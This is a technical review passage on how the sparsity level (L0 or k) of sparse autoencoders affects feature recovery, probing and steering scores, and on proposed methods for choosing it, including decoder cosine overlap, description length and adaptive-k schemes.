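### Why a small SAE needs a smaller k

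If k = 128 removes splitting, it might also make small SAEs more like large ones. Peng and colleagues tested this by replacing each of the three smaller SAEs with its k = 128 version and recounting how many latents persisted in the original wider SAEs.

| Width | Gemini, original k | Gemini, k = 128 | Nemotron, original k | Nemotron, k = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 59.2% | 43.2% | 50.6% | 41.0% |
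| 4,096 | 72.6% | 58.7% | 69.4% | 63.6% |
| 32,768 | 48.5% | 39.3% | 38.9% | 41.5% |

Persistence fell in five of the six cases. For Gemini, the drops were far larger than the differences between seeds, which were at most two percentage points.

The drop at width 512 could be an artefact of the comparison, because the replacement SAE no longer had the same k as the SAEs of width 1,024 to 4,096, which still had k = 32. A mismatch in k can't explain the drop at width 4,096. All the wider SAEs had k = 64 or 128, so raising the smaller SAE's k from 32 to 128 brought it closer to them overall, yet its latents matched theirs less often. At width 32,768, the replacement had the same k as both wider SAEs, and persistence rose slightly for Nemotron but still fell for Gemini.

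It seems that 128 is too high for the smaller SAEs. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso show why this might be, using their synthetic model with 50 features and a true L0 of 11. They trained SAEs with only 25 latents at values of k from 1 to 20. A 25-latent SAE should ideally learn the 25 most common features, and on average 7.6 of these are active at once. The latents were cleanest when L0 was near 7.6, and much more mixed when it was well above or below.

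An L0 of 11 would match the average number of active features in the data but would be too high for an SAE this narrow. On an average input, 3.4 of the 11 active features have no latent of their own. To use 11 latents anyway, the SAE has to activate some whose features are absent, and it can reduce its error by shifting their directions towards the features that have no latent. Even at an L0 of 7.6, the latents contained parts of the rarer features, because an SAE that is too narrow hedges at any L0.

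The same reasoning applies to the embeddings. With k = 128, an SAE of width 512 activates a quarter of its latents on every text. The same SAE would activate about 6% at k = 32, and the largest SAE activates about 0.1% at k = 128. A short question is unlikely to involve a quarter of the 512 most common features.

Setting k = 128 can both remove the dip for "a" and reduce persistence because the two tests measure different things. The F1 test measures whether the best latent for "a" fires on the right words. With a large k, it can fire alongside a latent for "ab", so there is less reason for it to stay off. Persistence is measured over the whole dictionary, and the spare activations that help the "a" latent may distort many others. In a narrow SAE, there may be no k that suits both common parents and the rest of the dictionary. Peng and colleagues didn't train the smaller SAEs at enough values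 of k to check this, but their results support the common practice of raising k along with width.

### How much error in k is tolerable

The recovery principle assumes that k equals the number of active features. To see what happens when it doesn't, Peng and colleagues generated 512-dimensional inputs, each with exactly eight active features. They trained SAEs with widths from 128 up to the total number of features and values of k from 1 to 32, which is an eighth to four times the correct value.

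They counted a feature's direction as recovered if some latent had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 with it, and its activation as recovered if some latent predicted its presence with an F1 score of at least 0.8. They conclude that an appropriate k is important but that there is some flexibility, though they don't give a range of acceptable values.

Setting k far below eight was especially harmful to activations. Latents in SAEs of different widths could still have matching directions, but they no longer fired on the same inputs, much like the "a" latent at width 2,048.

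Width mattered even when k was correct. In one version of the data, the features formed 1,024 families, each with a parent and two children. At k = 8, only 61.5% of the directions learned at width 128 persisted in all wider SAEs, compared with 91.8% at width 2,048. But measured by activations, 91.9% to 99.1% of latents persisted, depending on width. As we would expect from the one-latent dictionary for pets, the latent fires on the right inputs, but its direction contains parts of the children.

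The simulation may make k look easier to choose than it is. In the version without families, the frequencies fell so steeply that the 128 most common of the 4,096 features accounted for about 7.3 of the eight active features, by a rough calculation. Even the narrowest SAE therefore had an ideal k close to eight. In Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's model, the more common half of the features accounts for only 7.6 of the 11 active features, so a narrow SAE needs a noticeably lower L0. How quickly the best L0 rises with width depends on how much of the model's activity comes from rare features, which nobody knows for language models.

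### From text embeddings to language-model activations

Most SAE research is on activations inside language models, especially the residual stream, rather than on embeddings. An embedding summarises a whole text, while a residual-stream activation belongs to one token and also carries information the model needs to predict the next one. The number of active features, their frequencies and the relative strengths of parent and child features could all differ. Peng and colleagues describe a test on the residual stream as a natural next step, but no such replication seems to have appeared yet.

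The type of SAE could matter as well. Their SAEs use TopK, while Gemma Scope's use JumpReLU, whose penalty can be lower for a parent–child mixture than for two separate latents. Dorrell analyses a related case, SAEs with an L1 penalty and unlimited width, and finds that one optimal dictionary has a separate latent for every data point. Such a dictionary would be an extreme case of splitting, with no general latents.

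Such an SAE may need slightly fewer latents. One latent can reproduce every point on a straight line starting at the decoder bias, so the smallest optimal dictionary has one latent for each line needed to cover the data. A higher penalty reduces that number, because points close enough to the bias activate no latent. The recovery principle rules out this kind of dictionary because it excludes near-duplicate directions, but ordinary SAE training allows them.

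There is little sign of near-duplicate latents in Gemma Scope. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) looked for them because an SAE might use many similar latents to cover a feature that forms a curve or surface instead of a single direction. On layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, some SAEs had between 10 and 100 latents with a cosine above 0.97 to their nearest neighbour. In the one SAE examined closely, with a width of 262k and an L0 of 121, the nearest neighbour of each such latent was dead. Near-duplicates were much more common in an SAE for the image model Inception-v1. The Gemma result is some evidence against runaway splitting at these widths, but a parent feature can still lose its own latent and be represented only in mixed latents that are far from identical.

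Widening a residual-stream SAE adds new information as well as splitting existing latents. Leask and colleagues compared two Gemma Scope SAEs from the same layer, with 16k and 32k latents, and found that some latents in the larger one carried information the smaller one lacked. This is consistent with the list of features growing as the SAE widens, but the comparison doesn't show whether lost parent features return.

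L0 also affects how well latents match between layers. *Mechanistic Permutability* (2024) paired latents from Gemma Scope SAEs at different layers and found that matching worked best at an intermediate L0 and became harder when more than 100 latents were active. Differences between layers could interact with L0, so this result can't replace a comparison within one layer.

Gemma Scope already has most of the SAEs needed for a replication. At layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, one could take a parent feature such as "starts with S" and count the matching words on which its latent fails to fire in each 1M-wide SAE, with L0s from 19 to 207. If a low L0 causes these failures, they should decrease as L0 rises. Repeating the count at width 16k would show whether narrower SAEs eliminate the failures at a lower L0, or whether extra width makes them more common.

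## What probing and benchmarks show in language models

Because a language model's true features are unknown, researchers judge its SAEs by how well the latents work on tasks with known answers. The most common task is sparse probing. For example, to test whether an SAE has captured the concept "written in French", researchers collect texts in French and in other languages and find the latents whose average activation differs most between the two groups. They then train a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell the groups apart using only a few of those latents, usually between one and 16. If a single latent is enough, that latent is probably close to the concept.

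### Probing scores peak near an L0 of 200

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used sparse probing to study L0 in two small language models. They trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on layer 5 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 7 of Meta's Llama 3.2 1B. Each run used 500 million tokens from the Pile, a large public text dataset, and they ran three seeds at each L0. The probing tasks came from a benchmark by Kantamneni and colleagues that has more than 100 tasks. In both models, the F1 scores were highest at an L0 of about 200.

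On layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, where they used 1 billion tokens, probing was poor at low L0 with both BatchTopK and JumpReLU. The best scores again came near an L0 of 200–250, which they consider correct for this layer. They cite Kantamneni and colleagues' study and the paper that introduced Matryoshka SAEs as earlier evidence that SAEs with a low L0 do worse on downstream tasks.

A badly chosen L0 has a fairly small effect on probe performance. With 16 latents per probe, the plotted F1 scores for layer 12 stay between about 0.78 and 0.84, although L0 ranges from around ten to the thousands. Switching from a released SAE with an L0 of 70 to one with an L0 of 200 would probably raise F1 by a few hundredths at most.

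The peaks for two different models, probed at different layers, fall at about the same L0, which is also a little odd. The models may have similar numbers of active features, but the SAEs also had the same width, training text and probing tasks, any of which could affect where the peak falls. In synthetic data, narrower SAEs do best at a lower L0, so it would be useful to repeat the sweep at other widths. If the peak moved a lot with width, the value of 200 would be specific to SAEs with 32,768 latents rather than a property of the models.

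### Mixed latents or silent latents?

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso attribute the poor scores at low L0 to latents that mix correlated features. Their probing results don't rule out a simpler explanation. When few latents can be active, a latent with exactly the right direction may still be inactive on many inputs that contain its feature, because other features are stronger in those inputs.

At an L0 of 5, the ground-truth SAE from the 50-feature model had correct latents, but they missed more than half of the occurrences of their features, so a probe that used them would still do badly. A low probing score could therefore mean that the SAE has learned the wrong features, or that it has learned the right ones but its latents activate too rarely.

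The two explanations could be separated without training another SAE. One could lower the global threshold of the BatchTopK SAE trained at an L0 of 10 until about 200 latents are active per token, then rerun the probes. If the scores rose to the level of the SAE trained at an L0 of 200, the problem was mostly that useful latents were inactive at the original threshold. If the scores stayed low, training at an L0 of 10 had damaged the latents themselves, as the synthetic experiments predict.

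### Other measures favour other L0 values

Probing is the only common measure here with a clear peak at an intermediate L0. As L0 rises, reconstruction nearly always improves and absorption becomes less common, so choosing L0 by either of these would mean picking the highest value available.

In automated interpretability, one language model writes a short description of a latent from texts that activate it, and a second model uses the description to predict which other texts will activate the latent. The score is the share of correct predictions. L0 had little effect on this score in the Gemma Scope 2 measurements on Gemma 3 1B, so the test gives little guidance on whether a higher or lower L0 is better.

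Performance on causal editing also depends little on L0, at least above 160. The usual benchmark is RAVEL, which tests whether changing an SAE's latents can alter one fact without altering others. For example, one might replace some of the latent activations on "Paris" with those from "Tokyo", then check that the model now places Paris in Japan but still completes "People in Paris speak" with "French". In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, BatchTopK SAEs for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B scored between about 0.72 and 0.74 on this test at every L0 from 160 to 320.

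Even two sets of probing tasks can give different results. The SAEs in *Shaped SAEs* apply a learned linear transformation to the activations before encoding them. They beat the available baselines on SAEBench's probing tasks for both Gemma 2 2B and GPT-2, but on the tasks from Kantamneni and colleagues, the gains were marginal and the trends more variable. The choice of tasks could also change which L0 looks best, so a peak near 200 on one suite may not hold on another.

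### More recall, less precision

SynthSAEBench, the synthetic benchmark with 16,384 known features and a true L0 of 34, can show how L0 affects individual latents. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso treat each latent as a detector for the feature closest to it in direction. They measure the latent's precision, which is the share of its activations that occur when the feature is present, and its recall, which is the share of the feature's occurrences on which the latent is active. A higher L0 raised recall and lowered precision.

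We would expect this when more latents have to be active on every input. Suppose a feature is present on 100 inputs. At a low L0, its latent might be active on 70 inputs, 66 of them correct, which gives a precision of 0.94 and a recall of 0.66. At a higher L0, it might be active on 150 inputs, 95 of them correct, which gives a precision of 0.63 and a recall of 0.95. The F1 scores are almost the same, at 0.78 and 0.76, but the higher-L0 latent would be better for finding every instance of a dangerous request, while the lower-L0 latent would be easier to interpret from the texts that activate it.

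The highest average F1 of any SAE was about 0.88, achieved by a Matryoshka SAE. Logistic-regression probes trained on the same activations with the correct labels averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most frequent features. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the SAEs because each probe had a decision threshold tuned on labelled data, whereas a latent counted as detecting its feature whenever its activation was above zero. Tuning a threshold for each latent would probably close part of the gap.

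The L0 with the best F1 was usually not the true L0. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) measured F1 on the same data for 35 SAEs, covering five designs at seven L0 values from 15 to 45. In four designs, F1 fell steadily as L0 rose, so it was highest at an L0 of 15, the lowest tested. In the fifth, Matryoshka, F1 peaked at an L0 of about 25–30, and dead latents may explain the lower scores at smaller L0 values.

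The SAEs have a quarter as many latents as the data has features, so their ideal L0 should be somewhat below 34. But this can't fully explain the results, because a second measure of quality, the average cosine similarity between latents and true features after one-to-one matching, favoured a different L0. It rose gently or levelled off as L0 increased, while F1 declined. In this range, a higher L0 gave latents whose directions were at least as good but which were active on more of the wrong inputs. Even with every feature known, the best L0 depended on whether one cared more about a latent's direction or about when it was active.

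### A matched L0 is not enough

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, three of four SAE designs recovered few synthetic features even though their L0 matched the average number of features active in the data. The data had 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 active at a time, and the SAEs had 3,200 latents. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered almost none, although they explained roughly 67% of the variance. Only three of the 3,200 features had a BatchTopK latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8.

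In a more realistic version, some features were thousands of times more common than others. TopK recovered 43% of the features, still far more than the other designs. The features that the SAEs recovered were almost all among the most frequent.

The paper attributes TopK's success to its stricter rule, which requires the same number of active latents on every input and so gives training less freedom to find alternative solutions. All four designs had the same L0, so L0 can't explain why three of them failed. TopK's advantage also seems specific to such data, since on Gemma 2 2B it did no better than the other designs against the paper's random baselines.

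This setting is probably harder for an SAE than a language model would be. With 3,200 random directions in only 100 dimensions, a typical feature has a cosine of roughly 0.35 with its nearest neighbour, by a rough calculation. In SynthSAEBench the figure is about 0.15, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate is similar to the overlap among a billion features in a model the size of Gemma 2 2B. Features that overlap less should be easier to tell apart, so the experiment doesn't establish that SAEs with a well-chosen L0 fail this badly in practice.

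### Which scores track the true features

A probing peak near an L0 of 200 may not mean that the features are best there. Chanin tested several SAEBench scores by building synthetic versions and checking whether these ranked the 35 SAEs in the same order as the two measures of true quality.

Besides sparse probing, the tests included two that delete latents. Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a probe trained on biased data, such as examples in which every doctor is a man. It deletes the latents most closely linked to gender and measures how much of the bias disappears. Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) deletes the latents that matter most to a probe for one category, such as one profession, and checks whether probes for the other professions are much less affected.

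The table gives rank correlations, where 1 means that a score puts the SAEs in the same order as the true measure and −1 means the reverse order.

| Score | Correlation with direction quality | Correlation with F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Probing for one feature, 1 latent | +0.70 | +0.31 |
| Probing for one feature, 16 latents | +0.49 | −0.22 |
| Probing for a combination of features, 16 latents | +0.87 | +0.51 |
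| SCR, 10 latents deleted | +0.65 | +0.41 |
| SCR, 500 latents deleted | −0.64 | −0.42 |
| TPP, 10 latents deleted | −0.03 | −0.69 |
| TPP, 500 latents deleted | +0.60 | −0.49 |

Sparse probing did best, and it tracked the quality of the latents' directions more closely than it tracked their F1, because a probe learns its own threshold. If a latent is strongly active when its feature is present and weakly active on many other inputs, the probe can ignore the weak activations. But they lower the latent's F1 and would confuse a person reading a list of active latents. Probing scores may therefore peak at a higher L0 than is best for interpreting latents one by one. This is a reason to be careful with the peak at 200, particularly as F1 and direction quality were highest at different L0s in the synthetic data.

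Chanin recommends against using SCR and TPP at all. At the standard setting of 10 deleted latents, a perfect SAE scored lower on SCR than 11 of the 35 trained ones. With 500 deleted, both scores fell as SAEs for Gemma 2 2B were trained for longer. A better score on either test at a particular L0 is therefore only a weak reason to choose that L0.

The correlations in the table mix differences in L0 with differences in design, so they don't establish that probing can find the best L0 for a single design. In a smaller experiment that tests this more directly, Chanin made three variants of the synthetic data and trained five SAEs with a range of L0 values on each. The rank correlation between probing and direction quality was 0.90 on the variant with more variable feature strengths, 1.00 on the one with more frequent features, and zero on the one with features half as frequent.

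Chanin says the zero arose because direction quality didn't rise or fall steadily with L0 on that variant, and concludes that the probing score isn't at fault. This isn't very reassuring, because a score is most needed for choosing L0 when quality rises and then falls, and that is the one case here in which probing failed to track it. With only five SAEs per variant and one seed, the failure and the two successes could all be due to chance.

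### Noise, and what the probes leave out

Some of these scores are also too noisy for fine comparisons. Chanin ran each test five times on the same Gemma Scope SAE, changing only the test's random seed, and calculated the smallest reliable difference between two single runs. This threshold was 0.008 for probes with five latents on the large benchmark from Kantamneni and colleagues. It was 0.035 for probes with one latent on SAEBench's original version of sparse probing, which uses only five datasets, and 0.086 for SCR with 500 latents deleted.

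If these figures carry over, the score difference of several hundredths between the best and worst L0 in the layer 12 sweep is well above the noise, because it comes from the large benchmark. These tests are unlikely to distinguish closer values, such as an L0 of 180 and one of 220. Chanin also trained four very similar Matryoshka SAEs with three seeds each, and the seed and the stage of training affected most scores more than the choice of SAE did.

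A more basic limitation of sparse probing and automated interpretability is that they don't use the decoder. Chanin showed this by shuffling the decoder directions of a Gemma Scope SAE so that every latent had another latent's direction. The probing and interpretability scores stayed the same to within noise, while the RAVEL score fell from 0.697 to 0.290.

This matters for L0 because the mixing found in synthetic data is partly a problem with decoder directions. Mixing usually affects the encoder too, which is presumably how it lowers probing scores. But an SAE's latents could be active on the right inputs and still have badly mixed decoder directions, which probing would not detect.

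A trained SAE also needs to be compared with a random one at the same L0. Chanin gave an SAE random weights and adjusted its threshold until its L0 was about 124, like the trained SAE's. The random SAE's accuracy on the large probing benchmark was 0.745, compared with 0.881 for the trained SAE. Guessing would get half of the examples right, so most of the improvement over guessing needs no learned features.

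### SAEs with random parts

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* trained three versions of SAEs in which one part stays random. In the first, the decoder keeps its random starting directions. In the second, called "soft-frozen", each decoder direction can move but must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting direction. In the third, the encoder directions stay random and everything else can learn. The SAEs had 73,728 latents and were trained on 500 million tokens, at L0 values from 80 to 320. The results below are for BatchTopK on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B at an L0 of 160, averaged over three seeds.

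| Version | Variance explained | Probing accuracy, 1 latent | Probing accuracy, 5 latents | RAVEL score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Random decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Random encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

The paper concludes that current scores can't show whether an SAE has learned meaningful features. In single-latent probing, the differences are small. At an L0 of 225, the SAE with a random decoder and the fully trained one both scored 0.70. With tens of thousands of latents to choose from, some will correlate with almost any concept.

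Across three model layers and two designs, fully trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 single-latent probing comparisons and 20 of 30 RAVEL comparisons, so "match" overstates the results as a whole. The gaps widen with five latents per probe.

Two of the baselines, the frozen decoder and the soft-frozen decoder, are less random than they sound. Probing uses only the encoder, which can still learn when the decoder is frozen. The random encoder is therefore the fairer comparison for probing, and it did worst when probes used one latent. The soft-frozen decoder keeps each direction at a cosine of at least 0.8 to its starting point, but the direction can still have a cosine of 0.6 with a feature perpendicular to that starting point. That is a strong resemblance in a space of 2,304 dimensions, where unrelated directions have cosines of around 0.02. Good RAVEL scores from SAEs with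 soft-frozen decoders are compatible with their having learned real features, if rather noisily.

Tightening the limit to 0.95 lowers the highest such cosine to about 0.31. RAVEL's score then fell only from 0.728 to 0.681, and single-latent probing from 0.659 to 0.637. Even fairly weak resemblance to a feature therefore seems enough to score nearly as well on these tests, so they are poorly suited to detecting the moderate mixing that a wrong L0 might cause.

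Frozen SAEs could help explain why probing performance peaks near an L0 of 200. If SAEs with random encoders also did best there, the peak would have more to do with how many latents a probe can use than with the features the SAE has learned. If their scores were flat or peaked elsewhere, there would be a stronger case that 200 is the right L0 for learned features. The existing sweep starts at an L0 of 80, so it would have to be extended to the lower values at which trained SAEs do badly.

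### Does a low L0 explain weak steering?

On AxBench, a benchmark that includes steering, SAEs did worse than both prompting and simply adding the difference between average activations with and without a concept. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that the mixed latents caused by a low L0 are partly responsible, because steering with them could push a model's activations into combinations that never occurred in training. Their example is a token that represents a dog, a cat, a bird and a fish at once.

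The example doesn't fit their results very well. A token that refers to a dog rarely also refers to a cat, so the two features should be negatively correlated. In their experiments, a low L0 caused the latents for such features to include negative components of each other. Steering towards "dog" would then also steer away from "cat", which is strange but isn't the combination they describe. A latent that mainly represents "pet" could contain positive components of both "dog" and "cat", but this can result from having too few latents as well as from too low an L0.

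The synthetic data give a rough idea of how much mixing there might be. In Chanin's 35 SAEs, the average cosine between latents and their matched features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. At a cosine of 0.79, about 38% of the squared length of a latent's direction lies outside its feature, and at 0.56, about 69% does. Steering with such a latent would have substantial side effects, so the general idea is plausible. But these SAEs had L0 values both above and below the true one, and direction quality improved only slightly as L0 rose. Much of the mixing must therefore have other causes, such as the shortage of latents.

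There seems to be no published direct test of the conjecture. The RAVEL results come closest but are inconclusive, because they show little change between L0s of 160 and 320, while the conjecture is mainly about lower values. RAVEL also edits many latents together, choosing them with a trained mask, so unwanted parts of one latent can cancel those of another. Steering usually uses a single latent, so this cancellation can't occur.

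A proper test would use SAEs that differ only in L0, from about 10 to 2,000, like those already trained for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Researchers would pick the best latent in each SAE for each concept in a set, scale every direction to the same length, and compare the steering results with those from the difference in average activations. If low L0 is the main problem, steering should improve markedly as L0 rises towards 200, closing most of the gap with the simpler method. If the gap hardly changes, low L0 is not why the released SAEs steer poorly.

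## Methods for choosing L0

Sparse probing can help choose L0, but it needs labelled examples. Researchers have proposed several methods that need only the SAE or the activations. Some compare trained SAEs, and others set the number of active latents during training.

### Measuring overlap between latents

When L0 is too low or too high, latents tend to contain parts of the same features, so their directions overlap. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso measure this with the decoder pairwise cosine similarity, c_dec, which is the mean absolute cosine between all pairs of an SAE's decoder directions. For an SAE with h latents and decoder directions w_1 to w_h,

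c_dec = 2 / (h(h − 1)) · Σ |cos(w_i, w_j)|, summed over all pairs i < j

To choose L0 using c_dec, one trains SAEs at several L0 values with everything else fixed and looks for the L0 with the lowest c_dec. Calculating c_dec requires only the decoder weights.

For example, suppose three latents should represent three perpendicular features, f1, f2 and f3. In the correct dictionary every cosine is zero, so c_dec is zero. If the latents also mix in a fourth perpendicular feature, g, with coefficients of 0.5, 0.4 and −0.2, the first latent becomes 0.87·f1 + 0.5·g, and the others change in the same way. Only the g parts overlap, so the cosine between two latents is the product of their g coefficients. The three cosines are 0.20, −0.10 and −0.08, and c_dec is 0.38/3 ≈ 0.127. Without the absolute values, the cosines would nearly cancel and average 0.007.

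Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove the general result that if latents i and j contain a shared feature g with coefficients γ_i and γ_j, their cosine is γ_iγ_j, so c_dec is above zero whenever two latents share the feature. Their proof assumes that g has no latent of its own, which is the case when an SAE is too narrow. When L0 is too low, g usually does have a latent, and this makes c_dec more sensitive. A latent for g would have cosines of 0.5, 0.4 and −0.2 with the three mixed latents, which would raise c_dec to about 0.247.

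A dictionary can have a low c_dec and still be wrong. For example, the directions (f1 + f2)/√2 and (f1 − f2)/√2 are perpendicular, so they give a c_dec of zero, even though each mixes two features.

Superposition also makes mild mixing hard to detect. In the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B, two random directions have an average absolute cosine of about 0.017. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso expect mixing to outweigh this background, but a rough calculation suggests that only fairly strong mixing would. If every latent contained the same feature with a coefficient of 0.1, c_dec would rise by about 11%, but with a coefficient of 0.05 it would rise by less than 1%.

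### What the curves look like

In the synthetic model with 50 features, c_dec was lowest at the true L0 of 11, averaged over five seeds. JumpReLU SAEs gave much the same result. The minimum stayed close to 11 when the features overlapped because they were placed in only 40 dimensions. For SAEs with 25 latents, the minimum was at about 7.6, the average number of active features among the 25 most common. So minimizing c_dec seems to give the L0 that suits an SAE's width, which is more useful in practice than the true L0 of the data.

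The curves for language models are harder to read, although layer 7 of Llama 3.2 1B has a clear minimum, as in the toy models. On layer 5 of Gemma 2 2B, c_dec rises sharply at low L0, but at higher L0 the curve is nearly flat over a long range, with the minimum somewhere in that range. On layer 12, the minimum is around 200 for BatchTopK and 250–300 for JumpReLU.

For layer 5 of Gemma and for the Llama model, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore look at the "elbow", the point just before c_dec jumps as L0 falls. In both cases the elbow is at an L0 of about 200, where probing performance also peaks. But in the toy models the minimum of c_dec marked the true L0, not the elbow. The minimum and the elbow differ on layer 5 of Gemma, and the main reason for preferring the elbow is that it agrees with probing, so that agreement can't also count as independent support for c_dec. There is also no formula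 for locating the elbow, so two people could read different values from the same curve.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso say that c_dec is better at ruling out clearly wrong L0 values, especially low ones, than at finding a precise optimum. They recommend using it alongside probing where possible. They think it is most useful for models of biology or chemistry, which may have no labelled probing tasks.

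Dead latents could distort the c_dec curve, because the published code averages over every latent and a dead latent's overlap with other latents is not evidence of mixing. If the number of dead latents changes with L0, c_dec could change for that reason alone. Calculating c_dec for live latents only would be safer.

### Adjusting L0 during training

A sweep over L0 takes a lot of compute, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also tried to find the minimum of c_dec within one training run. Every 100 steps, their procedure averages c_dec over the last 10 steps. It then estimates the slope, g, by dividing the change in this average since the previous measurement by the change in L0. Adam, a standard gradient-descent optimiser, uses g to set the next L0.

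The search has to start with L0 too high and lower it, because an SAE trained at too low an L0 may never fully recover. As L0 falls, it crosses the flat part of the curve, where g is mostly noise, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso bias the slope to keep L0 falling when there is no clear signal.

The published formula for this, g − 0.1|g|, seems to have the wrong sign. Gradient descent lowers L0 when the slope g is positive. If noise makes g equal to +1 and −1 equally often, the formula turns these into +0.9 and −1.1, so L0 drifts up. Adding 0.1|g| instead would give +1.1 and −0.9, and L0 would drift down as intended.

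A harder problem is that the search can detect the elbow only after passing it. Changes in L0 take many steps to affect c_dec, so L0 may already be well below the right value when c_dec starts to rise. The method worked very well in toy models but needed a lot of tuning on language models. The starting L0, the size of the bias, the learning rate and the limits on each change all had a big effect.

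It might be simpler to lower L0 in stages, save the SAE after each one, and go back to the last SAE saved before c_dec rose. Each stage would have to be long enough for c_dec to settle, but lowering L0 too far would no longer permanently damage the SAE.

### Minimum description length

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, proposed an earlier criterion based on minimum description length, the principle of preferring the explanation that takes the fewest bits to transmit. Imagine sending someone a token's activation by listing its active latents and their strengths. If the SAE has D latents, it takes log₂ D bits to identify each active one and B bits to give its strength. The cost per token is then at most about

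L0 · (B + log₂ D)

For example, sending an activation with a GPT-2 SAE that has 25,000 latents and an L0 of 65 takes 1,405 bits per token, with 7 bits for the strength of each active latent. Sending all 768 entries of the activation at the same precision would take 5,376 bits.

At the opposite extreme, a dictionary could have one latent for every possible text of 128 tokens, so that only one latent is active for each text. Ayonrinde and colleagues give this code a description length of 13,993 bits, but they multiplied two terms that their formula adds. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so identifying the latent takes 128 × log₂ 50,257 ≈ 1,999 bits, and adding the other term, 7 bits, gives about 2,006. The ordinary SAE still has the shortest description, but by a much smaller margin than the published figure implies. It also explains only 93% of the variance, while the other two codes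 are exact.

Ayonrinde and colleagues tested the criterion on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. They trained SAEs with different widths and L0 values and compared those with the same reconstruction error. Narrow SAEs with a high L0 learned small fragments of digits, while wide SAEs with a low L0 learned latents that resembled whole digits from the dataset. The SAE with the shortest description was between these in width and L0, and its latents represented pen strokes that could appear in several digits.

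The comparison only works if the SAEs have nearly equal reconstruction error, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso object that this requirement makes it impossible to choose an L0 for a given width. At a width of 32,768 and with B = 7, the formula gives 22 bits per active latent, so an L0 of 50 takes 1,100 bits and an L0 of 200 takes 4,400. The lowest L0 therefore always gives the smallest total, unless the total also includes a penalty for errors.

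In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) account for errors by including in their total the bits needed to correct the reconstruction to a fixed accuracy. They also add a small share of the bits needed to send the dictionary. Because the total covers whatever an SAE with a low L0 leaves out, SAEs with different errors can be compared.

Fel and colleagues base the required accuracy on how much error other tasks can tolerate. In DINOv3, an image model, classification hardly suffered as long as the degraded activations kept about 80% of the variance, while depth estimation needed about 90%. They used the method to decide how many directions to group into one unit, not to choose L0. It could be adapted to choose L0, but a stricter accuracy requirement would tend to favour a higher L0, so the user would still partly determine L0 by setting the requirement.

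The shortest description also may not separate the features. Ayonrinde and colleagues consider two features, A and B, each of which is either present or absent. An SAE can have one latent for each feature, or three latents for "A alone", "B alone" and "both". The three-latent version always has the lower L0, but it doesn't always need fewer bits.

Suppose features A and B are each present on 20% of inputs. A dictionary could have two latents, one for each feature, or three, for A alone, B alone and both together. If the features are independent, they occur together on 4% of inputs, and encoding which latents are active takes about 1.44 bits per input with two latents and 1.51 with three. Description length is therefore lower with two latents, although L0 is lower with three. If the features occur together on 18% of inputs, two latents still take 1.44 bits but three take only 0.96, so description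 length is also lower with three. Choosing by description length is less biased towards combined latents than choosing by L0, but it can still reject the correct dictionary when features are strongly correlated.

### Matching the length of the activation

A fixed number of latents per token is hard to justify if some tokens involve more features than others. BatchTopK and JumpReLU let the number vary, depending on how many latents score above a threshold. Other designs calculate how many latents to use for each input.

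*Evaluating and Designing Sparse Autoencoders by Approximating Quasi-Orthogonality* (Lee, Davies and colleagues, 2025) uses the length of the activation vector to choose L0. If the features are perpendicular directions of length 1, the sum of their squared strengths equals the squared length of the activation. The paper's top-AFA method adds latents one at a time, strongest first. It keeps the number of latents for which the square root of their summed squared strengths is closest to the length of the activation.

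For the activation (3, 2, 1), with latents along the three axes, the target length is √14 ≈ 3.74. One latent gives a length of 3, two give 3.61 and three give 3.74, so the method uses all three. An extra loss term trains the SAE to keep the length given by the latents close to the target.

The length doesn't determine how many latents are active. One latent with a strength of 2 and four latents with a strength of 1 both give a length of 2, so the SAE can meet the target with many weak latents instead of a few strong ones.

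Lee and colleagues prove a bound on how far the two lengths can differ, but it gives no upper limit for their own SAEs. With 12,288 latents, it would give one only if every pair of latent directions had an absolute cosine below about 0.00008. This is impossible in 768 dimensions, because the Welch bound, a standard geometric result, implies that some pair of 12,288 directions must have an absolute cosine of at least about 0.035.

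With the recommended weight of 1/32 on the extra loss, the method led to extremely high L0 values, between 2,037 and 2,104 on three layers of GPT-2, whose activations have only 768 dimensions. With that many active latents, an SAE can reconstruct almost anything, and its dictionary is far from unique. The user has to choose this weight instead of k, and it has a large effect on L0. On layer 6, L0 was 315 with a weight of 1/128, 1,110 with 1/64 and 2,344 with 1/16.

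Lee and colleagues compared top-AFA with TopK and BatchTopK only on reconstruction and didn't test whether it recovers known features. On layer 6, top-AFA had almost the same error as BatchTopK with k = 1,024, which used half as many latents.

### Using the complexity of the text

Yao, Zhang and Du (2025), in *AdaptiveK*, let k depend on how complex a text is. They asked GPT-4.1-mini to rate texts from 0 to 10, based on qualities such as vocabulary, syntax and density of ideas. They then trained a linear probe to predict the rating from a language model's activation on the last token. During SAE training, the predicted complexity c determines k:

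k = k_min + (k_max − k_min) / (1 + e^(−s(u − 0.5))), where u = (c − c_min) / (c_max − c_min)

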